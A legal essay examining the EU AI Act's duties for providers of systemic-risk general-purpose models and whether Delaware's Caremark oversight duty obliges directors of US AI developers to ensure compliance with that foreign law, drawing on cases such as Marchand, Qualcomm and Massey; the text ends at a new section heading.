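# EU AI Act systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice: what they require of the boards of US AI developers

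## The EU rules for the most capable models and Delaware's duty of oversight

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in Europe have extra duties under the Act. Most of these companies are American, and many are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them, wherever the business is run. For thirty years, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that their company obeys the law. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that set it out.

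European lawmakers wrote the EU rules for the most capable models to bind companies. Delaware's duty of oversight, which judges developed separately and case by case, applies to corporate directors.

### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies the rules to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, including providers based in the United States. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it to deal with the authorities. The authority for these models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the Union's executive.

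All providers of general-purpose models must keep some documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the Union. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

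Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the lawmakers chose a proxy, the amount of computation used to train the model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model exceeds the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their computation in advance, so this first deadline can fall before the model is finished.

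A provider can try to rebut the presumption by persuading the Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can move the threshold as the technology changes. A company that trains a model just under the threshold therefore has no guarantee of staying outside the rules.

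Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), adds four duties for models in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks the model could create at Union level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

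These phrases are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is the official attempt to specify what would satisfy them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a company may sign all of the Code, part of it or none. A company that declines the Code must still meet all four duties. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

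### Dates and fines

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office supported companies, received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies. The Commission gained the powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply.

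The duties were legally binding throughout the year without enforcement, even though breaches could not yet be punished. A company's duty to comply dates from 2025 for any model released since then, and from 2027 for older models. A company with a long catalogue will have models in both groups, which is why Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out the date for each model and record their reasons.

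In July 2026 the Union amended the Act but left these dates unchanged, although reports of a delay could suggest otherwise. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is generally known as the AI Omnibus. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. In Article 113, which lists the Act's starting dates, lawmakers rewrote points (a) and (c) and added a point (d), but they did not change point (b), which started the general-purpose model rules in August 2025. They also did not change the article on fines or the paragraph that gives older models until 2027. Wilson Sonsini reads the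 amendment in the same way.

In the Omnibus, lawmakers made one change that is relevant to the Code: they removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. In the recital explaining the change, the European Union describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and granting no "presumption of conformity". Companies that follow a harmonised standard get this presumption, which means the authorities start by assuming that they comply. Companies that have signed the Code, called signatories, can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but don't get the presumption.

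The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, it has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In serious cases the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and for some companies losing the European market would cost more than the fine.

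These duties fall on the company. The Commission fines the provider, and the rules on general-purpose models contain no penalty for an individual director who never asked whether the evaluations had taken place. Anyone seeking to hold that director to account would have to rely on the law of the place where the company is incorporated.

### The duty of oversight

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts generally will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on an informed basis, even if it turned out badly. The rule is harder to apply when the company broke the law and the directors made no decision because nobody had told them about it.

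Chancellor Allen (1996) faced that situation in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Federal law forbade it to pay doctors for referring patients whose bills the government covered. Prosecutors alleged that it had done so and had disguised some of the payments as research grants and consulting fees. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued to make the directors bear the loss, then agreed to a settlement that promised better compliance but required no payment from the directors. Allen had only to decide whether the settlement was fair, but that depended on the strength of the claim, so he had to say what the law required of a board.

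In the leading precedent, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing. Allen read that holding narrowly. He reasoned that directors may assume their employees are honest but cannot supervise a company without information about it. He also noted that new federal sentencing rules had made corporate crime far more expensive and had rewarded companies with good compliance programmes. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system adequate to bring legal problems to their attention in time. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgment and accepted that no system would catch everything.

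He wrote that directors could be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an utter failure to try to set up any reasonable reporting system. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and thought Caremark's own directors would almost certainly have won.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and gave it the form that courts still use. Shareholders of a bank, AmSouth, had sued its directors. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that warnings go unheeded. Courts call such warnings red flags, meaning signs from which a person acting in good faith would recognize that the company is breaking the law or may be about to.

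Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith. In the passage Compliance Week quotes, the court required the plaintiff to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Even gross carelessness is not enough. A board that honestly tried to build a good system but built a poor one has not breached the duty of oversight.

*Stone* also changed which duty a failure of oversight breaches. The shareholders in *Caremark* had accused the directors of breaching their duty of care, the duty to be attentive. *Stone* treats a conscious failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, the duty to act faithfully in the company's interest. The distinction affects whether directors pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for breaches of care, and Caremark's directors had pointed to such a clause, but no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Oversight claims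 are very hard to prove, but a director who loses one cannot use the charter to avoid damages.

### Blue Bell

For years, the practical lesson of these cases was that directors were safe if they had some compliance system on paper, but a case about ice cream cast doubt on that.

Blue Bell Creameries was one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. In early 2015, listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. According to the opening of the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an outside investment, which reduced the value of its existing shares. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives in 2017.

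The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for such cases, dismissed the suit in 2018. According to The Texas Lawbook, the court reasoned that Marchand had described ineffective oversight, but the law required him to show that oversight was absent. That was a fair reading of *Stone*. Blue Bell had food-safety manuals and commissioned occasional audits, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers reported to the board on operations.

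The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in June 2019. Chief Justice Leo Strine and his colleagues focused on what the board itself had done about food safety, which on the facts alleged was almost nothing. The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it, and no standing requirement that managers bring safety problems to the directors. According to the passage reproduced in Hunton's *Board Oversight Why Directors Must Care About Caremark*, management received reports in a key period before the deaths that amounted to red flags, or at least yellow ones, but the board minutes contain no sign that anyone passed them on. The directors heard some of the good news about safety but did not see the unfavorable reports.

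Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had complied with the food-safety rules. The court rejected this argument because, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) explain in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*, nominal compliance with the regulator's requirements did not show that the board was monitoring anything. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up board-level monitoring of the company's "central compliance risks", meaning the legal risks on which the business depends. Food safety was plainly one of these risks for a company that made only ice cream. If a board has made no such effort, a court may infer bad faith.

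The court said that it was applying *Caremark*, but Lew, Andrews and Kumar (2023), in *Delaware Court of Chancery emphasises risk-based approach to oversight duty*, think that it went further. They argue that Allen would almost certainly have been less dismissive of the claim against Caremark's directors under today's approach, because the board had a general compliance committee but none specifically responsible for health-care law. They may overstate this slightly, since Allen's opinion records that management did tell the board about its training on the referral rules. But they are right that a general compliance function is a weaker defence after *Marchand* than it was before. A judge will want to see what the board did about the particular law whose breach would harm the company most.

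When Marchand won in 2019, the court assumed that his allegations were true and held that, if so, he had a case. The trial came almost seven years later, in February and March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) described it as the first to test the limits of an oversight claim. Until then, thirty years of Caremark law had produced many motions to dismiss but no trial. In the week after the trial closed, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) rated a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had surprised the court.

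### Why most of these suits end early

When directors harm their company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. Boards rarely sue their own members, but a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. If the Commission fined an AI developer, a shareholder could bring a derivative suit to try to recover the company's loss from the directors.

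The decision to sue normally belongs to the board, so Delaware lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf only if the board has wrongly refused a request to sue or the complaint sets out specific facts showing that asking would have been pointless. Plaintiffs in oversight cases nearly always rely on the second condition. They usually try to show that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability and so could not judge the matter impartially. Since liability requires bad faith, the plaintiff must present concrete evidence of the directors' state of mind at the start, before gaining any right to question them under oath. That evidence has to come from press reports, regulators' findings and whatever board records the shareholder can obtain from the company, which are often not enough. After *Stone*, Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets The "Duty"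 To Act In Good Faith* said that a complaint that points to no red flags "has a good chance of being dismissed".

A recent pharmaceutical case illustrates how much this hurdle matters. After Teligent went bankrupt, an administrator sued its former directors in the company's own name, so there was no board to ask first. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, the court in September 2025 asked only whether the claim was reasonably conceivable, and it let the main claim proceed, which was that the board had no real system for monitoring compliance with drug regulation. Even under that test, it dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. The two kinds of oversight claim can undermine each other, because if reports to the board were as poor as the administrator alleged, the directors probably had not understood how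 serious the warnings were.

More oversight suits have survived since *Marchand*, but plaintiffs still need evidence of bad faith, even after a dramatic accident. On 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the Boeing door plug that blew out in flight in January 2024. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) notes that the complaint had ninety-five pages on routine reports to the board and its committees, which the plaintiffs presented as dozens of ignored warnings. The judge, Morgan Zurn, saw them as evidence that the board was receiving information and deciding what to do about it. In the court's view, a red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty.

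The same ruling lets directors use their judgment about how to manage a business risk but gives them no discretion to disobey a clear legal obligation. If the Article 55 duties are only a business risk, the board of an American developer may weigh the cost of complying against the likely fine, and a court would probably defer to its choice. If they count as clear legal obligations under Delaware law, the board may not choose to break them, even if doing so would be profitable, and it may also need a system for tracking whether the company is complying.

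The cases so far do not settle whether a European regulation counts as law that the directors of a Delaware corporation must oversee. Caremark broke federal rules on medical referrals, AmSouth's troubles arose under federal banking law, and Blue Bell was subject to federal and state food regulation. Allen wrote of "applicable legal standards" and had no reason to ask whether they could include a foreign one. *How the EU Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Could Reshape Corporate America* (Enriques, Gatti and Shapira, 2026) considers a different European law, which makes large companies answer for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. It concludes that the directive significantly increases American directors' exposure to oversight claims, because it turns largely discretionary matters into central legal risks. That is a prediction by three law professors, and it assumes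 that the duty of oversight covers European law, which a defendant's lawyers would dispute first.

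## Whether Delaware's duty to obey the law covers foreign law

William Moon, a law professor at the University of Maryland, has made the fullest argument that Delaware's duty to obey the law covers foreign law. He wrote three papers on the subject between 2024 and 2026 and a blog post in April 2026. No Delaware court has squarely adopted or rejected his view. A shareholder suing an AI developer's directors over Article 55 would probably still start from his argument, because each step of it has at least some support in the cases.

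### Moon's argument

Everyone in Delaware accepts the starting point: directors may not knowingly have their company break the law, even if it would make money by doing so. Moon (2026), in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, follows another scholar, Elizabeth Pollman, in splitting this rule in two. A duty of obedience forbids directors to act with the intention of violating the law, and the duty of oversight makes them watch for violations by the people below them. Most American scholars regard the rule as mandatory, meaning that shareholders and directors cannot agree to drop it. (Moon's complaint in that paper is that a company can escape it anyway, by reincorporating somewhere more lenient, such as Nevada.)

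Delaware judges say directors must respect "positive law", meaning enacted law rather than custom, morality or voluntary standards. Moon cites *Guttman v. Huang* (2003), in which Vice Chancellor Leo Strine, later Delaware's chief justice, wrote that directors cannot act loyally by causing a company to violate "the positive law it is obliged to obey". That wording ties the duty to whatever law binds the company, and an American company that sells in France must obey many French laws.

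*The Brussels Effect and the Extraterritoriality of Delaware Corporate Law*, a set of slides by Moon, takes its definition of positive law from *Freedman v. Adams* (2012), in which the Court of Chancery described it as "codes, statutes, and regulations that are applied and enforced in the courts". The court did not limit this description to American codes or courts, and Moon concludes that sustained violations of foreign law can support a claim against directors even when no American law has been violated.

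I would be a mistake to rest too much on *Freedman*, though.

The shareholder in *Freedman* complained that the board of XTO Energy, a Texas gas producer, had paid executives bonuses in a form the company could not deduct from its taxes. Giving up a tax deduction breaks no law, and the court had no reason to consider foreign statutes. A later judge could read "the courts" as American courts without contradicting the decision. Still, the ordinary meaning of the words favours Moon, and a judge who wanted to exclude foreign law would have to add a limit that the definition lacks.

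Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place of incorporation governs the relations between a company and its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. Delaware law therefore governs the duties of a Delaware company's directors even if the events in question took place in Brussels. Syfert's *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis*, an entry in a case-law database, collects later decisions that quote the Delaware Supreme Court's 1987 definition of internal affairs as matters "peculiar to the relationships" among these parties. In *McDermott* itself, the court followed the same rule for a foreign company, applying Panamanian law to a dispute over shareholder votes because the parent company was Panamanian.

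Under the internal affairs doctrine, a court applies Delaware's duty of loyalty to what the directors of a Delaware corporation did about a European rule. The doctrine does not settle whether breaking that rule is the kind of lawbreaking that makes a director disloyal. That depends on the meaning of "positive law", which in turn depends on a sentence from a case about tax deductions.

Moon (2025), in *Transnational Corporate Law Litigation*, proposes using the theory as an alternative to suits under the Alien Tort Statute, a federal law that covers violations of international law. Foreign victims of corporate abuses sued under that statute in American courts for decades, but the US Supreme Court has nearly closed that route. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), people who said they had been trafficked as children to work on cocoa plantations in the Ivory Coast lost because most of the relevant conduct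 had happened abroad. Under Moon's proposal, shareholders would instead sue the directors in Delaware for letting the company break the domestic law of the country concerned. The judge would apply Delaware law to the directors and treat the foreign violation as one of the facts.

Moon's example, in *Transnational Corporate Accountability Through American Corporate Law* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024), is Southern Peru Copper. Residents of Peru claimed that pollution from the company's mines and refineries had given them lung disease, and a federal court in New York dismissed their suit in 2002 because they had not shown a breach of international law. But Peru had enacted its own environmental laws in 1993. The Peruvian government reviewed the operations once or twice a year, the company had paid fines and restitution to farmers, and several suits were pending in Peruvian courts. Moon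 argues that these were red flags and that a board allowing the violations to continue would have faced a plausible loyalty claim in Delaware. Nobody brought that claim, so the example shows what a complaint might look like but not whether it would succeed. Moon also accepts that his theory does not cover conduct that local law permits, however harmful.

*The Brussels Effect and the Extraterritoriality of Delaware Corporate Law* (Moon 2024), the paper closest to the present question, applies the theory to the European directive on human rights and environmental harm in supply chains. In February 2026, the Union narrowed the directive to companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Moon's follow-up after that change, *The Brussels Effect and the Extraterritoriality of Delaware Corporate Law, Revisited*, argues that the smaller scope may even help plaintiffs, since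 European compliance is likely to matter most for the companies still covered. Moon concedes there that much of Delaware's case law on compliance involves violations of US federal or state law.

### The closest cases

*Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm* (2004) arose from alleged bribery in Brazil. The Court of Chancery wrote, in a sentence that Moon and many others quote, that directors and others in positions of trust may not run a company "in an illegal fashion", however profitable they expect the illegality to be. The case appears to support Moon because the court put no territorial limit on that principle, even though the alleged bribery was abroad.

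*Metro* did not settle whether violating foreign law alone breaches the duty. Bribing officials is a crime in Brazil, but since 1977 the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has also made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, so a court could call bribery in Brazil illegal without relying on Brazilian law. The decision establishes that expected profit is no excuse for breaking the law, but the court at most assumed that it makes no difference where the wrongdoing happens.

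Puda Coal was a Delaware corporation whose business was in China. Its chairman sold assets there without authority, and the independent directors failed to discover it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Independent Director Duties of Delaware Corporations with Foreign Operations* (2013), Strine refused to dismiss the claim against those directors and treated it as a loyalty claim. Ruling from the bench, he said that good faith requires directors of such a company to spend a lot of time in China, be able to cope with the language, hire capable accountants and lawyers, and have controls that tell them whether the company still owns its assets.

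*Puda Coal* is strong authority that a director's duty is no weaker when the business is far away. A director of a San Francisco AI company could not use distance to excuse a failure to monitor European compliance. But the wrong in *Puda Coal* was a chairman's disloyalty to his own company, which Delaware law forbids regardless of Chinese law. Strine therefore did not need to decide, and did not decide, whether violating a Chinese statute would breach the duty to obey the law.

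The Qualcomm litigation is the closest case to a suit over the AI Act. Qualcomm, a Delaware corporation based in San Diego, designs mobile phone chips and owns patents that phone makers cannot avoid using. In 2015, a pension fund for firefighters in Melbourne, Florida, sued Qualcomm's directors. Vice Chancellor Montgomery-Reeves (2016) summarised the complaint in *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters Pension Trust Fund v. Paul E. Jacobs, et al* as alleging that the directors had repeatedly let the company violate "international antitrust laws" and had ignored the warnings.

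The fund pointed to four warnings. In April 2009 Qualcomm agreed to pay a competitor, Broadcom, $891 million to settle a suit under American antitrust statutes. Three months later the Korea Fair Trade Commission found that Qualcomm had abused its dominance of the Korean chip market, where its share was 99.4%, and fined it $208 million. In September 2009 the Japan Fair Trade Commission found that Qualcomm had coerced Japanese manufacturers into giving up patent rights, and ordered it to stop. In February 2015 China's National Development and Reform Commission found that Qualcomm had charged for expired and unwanted patents, among other abuses, and the company agreed to pay about $975 million, or 8% of its 2013 sales in China.

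Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims* (2016) says the suit concerned antitrust violations in the United States and other countries. That is accurate, but the claims of American violations had little support. Broadcom had settled its suit, Qualcomm maintained in its public filings that the suit had no merit, and no American court had found a violation. Every official finding that Qualcomm had broken the law came from a foreign authority applying foreign law.

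Montgomery-Reeves dismissed the case because the fund had neither asked the board to sue nor shown that asking would be futile. The main reason, according to *Qualcomm's antitrust troubles don't implicate directors in derivative suit* (Sherry, 2016), was that even if the settlement and the foreign rulings were red flags, the fund had not adequately alleged that the board responded to them in bad faith. Qualcomm paid the Korean fine but appealed to the Seoul High Court and then to Korea's Supreme Court. It won a stay of the Japanese order from the Tokyo High Court and contested the order at more than twenty hearings. It accepted the Chinese decision, but the fund sued less than two months later, so the board had had little time to respond. Chief Justice Strine (2017) and his colleagues affirmed the dismissal in a one-sentence order that adopted the lower court's reasons.

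It is unclear how much this helps Moon. According to the opinion's summary of the arguments, the directors argued that the fund had not shown bad faith, not that Korean, Japanese or Chinese law fell outside the duty. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the foreign findings could be red flags, but dismissed the case for a different reason. Potter Anderson's *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters’ Pension Trust Fund v. Jacobs*, a Delaware law firm's note on the case, says a plaintiff must first allege actual or imputed knowledge that the company "was violating the law", without specifying whose law.

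The Qualcomm case is the best evidence available that foreign law counts, but it is not a holding on the question, because judges often assume a point they do not need to decide. If the experienced defence lawyers or the Delaware judge had thought foreign competition law irrelevant to directors' duties, they could have used that ground to dispose of most of the complaint quickly, but none of them seems to have done so.

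### The Alphabet settlement

In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, settled a derivative suit in which pension funds accused its directors and executives of exposing the company to years of antitrust liability. Alphabet admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board committee on risk and compliance. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and the European Commission had fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases between 2017 and 2019, so the settlement can look like a precedent for holding directors accountable for breaches of European law.

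The Google settlement is a poor guide to whether the duty covers foreign law. The funds sued in a federal court in California, and a settlement does not resolve any question of law. The funds also did not need the European decisions to show illegality, because Google had already lost three American antitrust cases by the time of the settlement. A federal judge in Washington had held that it unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search, another in Virginia had ruled against it over advertising technology, and a jury in San Francisco had found against its app store. The Commission's decisions could serve as early warnings that the board should have noticed, but the outcome does not show how much they would have counted on their own. The case does suggest the kind of remedy to expect. The shareholders obtained a new committee and a compliance budget, both of which a board can adopt before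 anyone sues.

### Objections

No reported Delaware decision has held directors liable for breaches of foreign law alone. That is limited evidence against a duty to obey foreign law, because oversight claims of any kind hardly ever reach trial. Decisions on motions to dismiss are a fairer comparison, and they provide somewhat stronger evidence, since the recent successes that Moon lists involve American rules on money laundering, aviation, and food and drugs. Moon argues from principle that the duty covers foreign law, and supports this with definitions that judges wrote with other problems in mind.

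In *Brief Comments on The Brussels Effect and the Extraterritoriality of Delaware Corporate*, a discussion of Moon's essay at a London symposium, Schilling de Carvalho (2023) asked whether anti-corruption cases offered a parallel. Many of those cases involve wrongdoing abroad, but the American bribery statute is nearly always relevant too, as it was in the background of *Metro*. *Qualcomm* is the best answer to a sceptic who says that Delaware judges have only ever enforced American law against conduct overseas, because the findings in Seoul, Tokyo and Beijing did not rest on US statutes. Plaintiffs suing an AI developer may be able to avoid the problem by pleading a breach of American law as well. California, for example, passed a law in September 2025 that overlaps with parts of Article 55, including the reporting of serious incidents.

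Directors also cannot know the law of every country where someone uses their product. Moon agrees, and says that his theory requires only that managers of companies with significant operations in a foreign country make good-faith efforts to comply with local law there. The requirement of bad faith largely resolves this problem, since a director who has never heard of an obscure licensing rule is not consciously disregarding it. That excuse is implausible for the AI Act. A board that has not heard of the notice its company owes the Commission, or of the representative it must appoint in the Union, is poorly informed about its own company.

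I find the next objection harder, because foreign rules can be wrong, or at least open to dispute.

Regulators' findings don't always stand. In September 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the third of the Commission's fines on Google, €1.49 billion over search advertising. Japan's competition regulator withdrew its own order against Qualcomm in 2019, ten years after issuing it. If directors had to treat every foreign finding as the law, they would give up defences the company was entitled to raise.

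Under Delaware law, a board that contests a foreign decision on serious legal advice is not knowingly breaking the law, because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the company is complying. Qualcomm's directors benefited from this protection, but it lasts only while the dispute is real. Once a company has lost its last appeal, or has accepted a decision as Qualcomm did in China, directors who let the same conduct continue can no longer say they thought it was lawful.

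Foreign law can also conflict with American policy. According to Enriques and colleagues, several US lawmakers complained that the European supply-chain directive would subject American companies to treaties the United States never ratified. A Senate bill introduced in March 2025 would forbid certain American companies from complying with foreign rules of that kind. A Delaware judge might hesitate to punish directors for resisting a law that their own government opposes. Moon leaves the subject of conflicting legal obligations to future research.

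If Congress forbade compliance with a foreign rule, federal law would override any Delaware duty to follow it, and a director who obeyed Congress could hardly be acting in bad faith. Criticism from officials or members of Congress has no such effect. The foreign law still binds the company, which must still pay any fines. A company that objects to the rules can lawfully stop selling in that market, but its directors cannot safely stay in the market and quietly decide not to comply.

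Defence lawyers may frame this as a question of sovereignty. American courts traditionally decline to enforce other countries' tax and penal laws, and a fine under the AI Act looks penal. But in a derivative suit the court would be enforcing a Delaware duty, and any damages would go to the company, not the Commission. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), when it upheld American fraud convictions for smuggling liquor into Canada to evade Canadian taxes. The majority held that the prosecution enforced an American statute, even though applying it required the judges to consider Canadian tax law.

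### Whether directors may treat a fine as a price

The most radical objection would apply to American law as well. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two pioneers of the economic analysis of company law, wrote in 1982 that managers "should violate the rules when it is profitable to do so". They argued that lawmakers show how much they want a rule followed by the penalty they set, so a company that would gain more than the penalty should break the rule and pay, much as a delivery firm might budget for parking tickets. They were writing about economic regulation and excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

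On this view a board could simply compare the cost of evaluating and securing its models with the maximum fine of 3% of turnover, discounted by the chance of getting caught.

Delaware has rejected the price theory. Besides *Metro*, the leading authority is *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine that killed 29 people. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had knowingly tolerated violations of safety rules. Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and dismissed the scholarly argument that directors could be loyal while knowingly causing the company to break the law. A claim that directors approved a plan to profit from breaking the law is now called a *Massey* claim. The price theory also fits the AI Act badly. The Commission can request the withdrawal of a model as well as impose a fine, so the penalty is not a fixed sum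 that a company can pay to carry on.

A better version of the objection accepts all this for American statutes but asks why Delaware should extend the same respect to foreign ones. The answer depends on what the duty to obey the law is for. If it exists to protect shareholders from losses, it should cover foreign law, because a fine paid in Brussels costs them as much as a fine paid in Washington. But that purpose cannot explain why directors may not break the law when doing so is profitable. Pollman, whom Moon quotes, says the duty protects "a public realm to which corporate law must subscribe". Her account explains the ban on profitable lawbreaking very well, but it leaves more room to argue that the public realm is the American one, since a Delaware court has a more obvious stake in the authority of Congress than in that of the European Parliament.

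Moon offers a reply of sorts in his slides, which describe large corporations as parasitic on the law and administrative capacity of modern states. That is a reason for them to obey every state whose markets and courts they use. A Delaware judge probably would not put it that way, but could reach the same result with less theory by relying on Strine's phrase about the law a company "is obliged to obey", since American companies that sell in Europe are plainly obliged to obey European law. A rule that excluded foreign law would also let the directors of a Delaware corporation knowingly plan crimes in any country as long as the United States had no matching statute, and it is hard to imagine the court that decided *Massey* accepting that.

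### The AI Act as positive law

Article 55 fits the *Freedman* definition more comfortably than the supply-chain directive does. Under the EU treaties, a directive tells member states what result to achieve, and each must then pass its own law to achieve it. That is why Moon says that the supply-chain rules become positive law only once member states have put them into domestic law. A regulation needs no such step. It binds companies directly in every member state from the date it applies, and the AI Act is a regulation. (The word can mislead American readers, for whom a regulation is usually a rule made by an agency. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted the AI Act as legislation, so its nearest American equivalent is a statute.)

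The definition also requires courts to apply and enforce the law. The Commission enforces Article 55 in the first instance, but Article 101 of the Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over the Commission's fines, so the court can cancel, reduce or increase them. This is similar to the American rules in the successful oversight cases, which agencies enforce and courts review.

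The better view is that the Act's systemic-risk duties were positive law in *Freedman*'s sense even in the year before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, because the company had to obey them from the first day and lawmakers had only postponed the penalties. But a defendant might argue that a law nobody could yet enforce was not positive law, so a plaintiff would be wise to rely on what directors did, or failed to do, after 2 August 2026.

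A rule's clarity matters more than how a court classifies it. A duty to notify the Commission within two weeks is easy to understand, and a board that decided to ignore it would be choosing to break the law. A duty to mitigate systemic risks is much vaguer, and two honest companies could read it differently. Directors who adopted a defensible reading on the basis of advice would be in roughly the same position as Qualcomm's board, even if the Commission later disagreed. The Code of Practice may help clarify the vaguer duties, but it is voluntary, so it is not itself positive law.

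A Delaware court would probably accept Article 55 as law that directors must not knowingly let the company break. The definitions support that reading, the Qualcomm litigation proceeded on that assumption, and few judges would want to defend the results of the contrary rule. But the Delaware Supreme Court has not decided the question, and a defendant with enough at stake could still ask it to.

### Proving European law in Delaware

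American courts once treated foreign law as a fact to be proved by witnesses. The Court of Chancery now follows its Rule 44.1, which resembles the federal rule. A party that intends to rely on another country's law must give notice in its pleadings or another written document. The judge may then consider any relevant material, including expert testimony, even if it would not normally be admissible as evidence. The judge's conclusion is treated as a ruling of law, so the Delaware Supreme Court can review it afresh on appeal.

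A party that relies on foreign law must raise the issue and prove what that law is, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Germaninvestments v. Allomet* (2020), a dispute that involved Austrian law. If nobody does so, Delaware courts generally apply their own law. That default would not help a shareholder in an AI case, because Delaware has no equivalent of Article 55.

A Delaware court could read the Act in its official English version but would have more difficulty deciding what it means. Each side would probably hire a European law professor or a retired judge to explain what "state of the art" evaluation requires, and the experts would disagree. Only the Court of Justice can give a final answer, and it may not interpret Article 55 for years because the Commission gained its power to fine so recently. A Delaware court cannot refer a question to the Court of Justice during a case,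 as member state courts can, so the Chancery judge would have to predict the answer or pause the suit until the European proceedings had ended.

Rule 44.1 makes the meaning of foreign law a question of law, so a plaintiff cannot survive a motion to dismiss merely by asserting that the company broke Article 55. At that stage, the judge must accept the facts alleged in the complaint but need not accept its reading of a European statute.

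A shareholder's case would be much easier to prove if the Commission had already issued a decision. In the Qualcomm case, the plaintiff's lawyers filed the Korean, Japanese and Chinese decisions as exhibits, and the judge could assume that they were red flags without working out what Korean competition law required. A Commission decision against an AI developer could likewise serve as a warning that the company had demonstrably received. Without one, the shareholder would have to prove what Article 55 required, that the company fell short of it, and that the directors knew.

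## Which developers' boards owe the duty

The duty of oversight reaches the board of an American AI developer only if the developer or its parent is a Delaware corporation.

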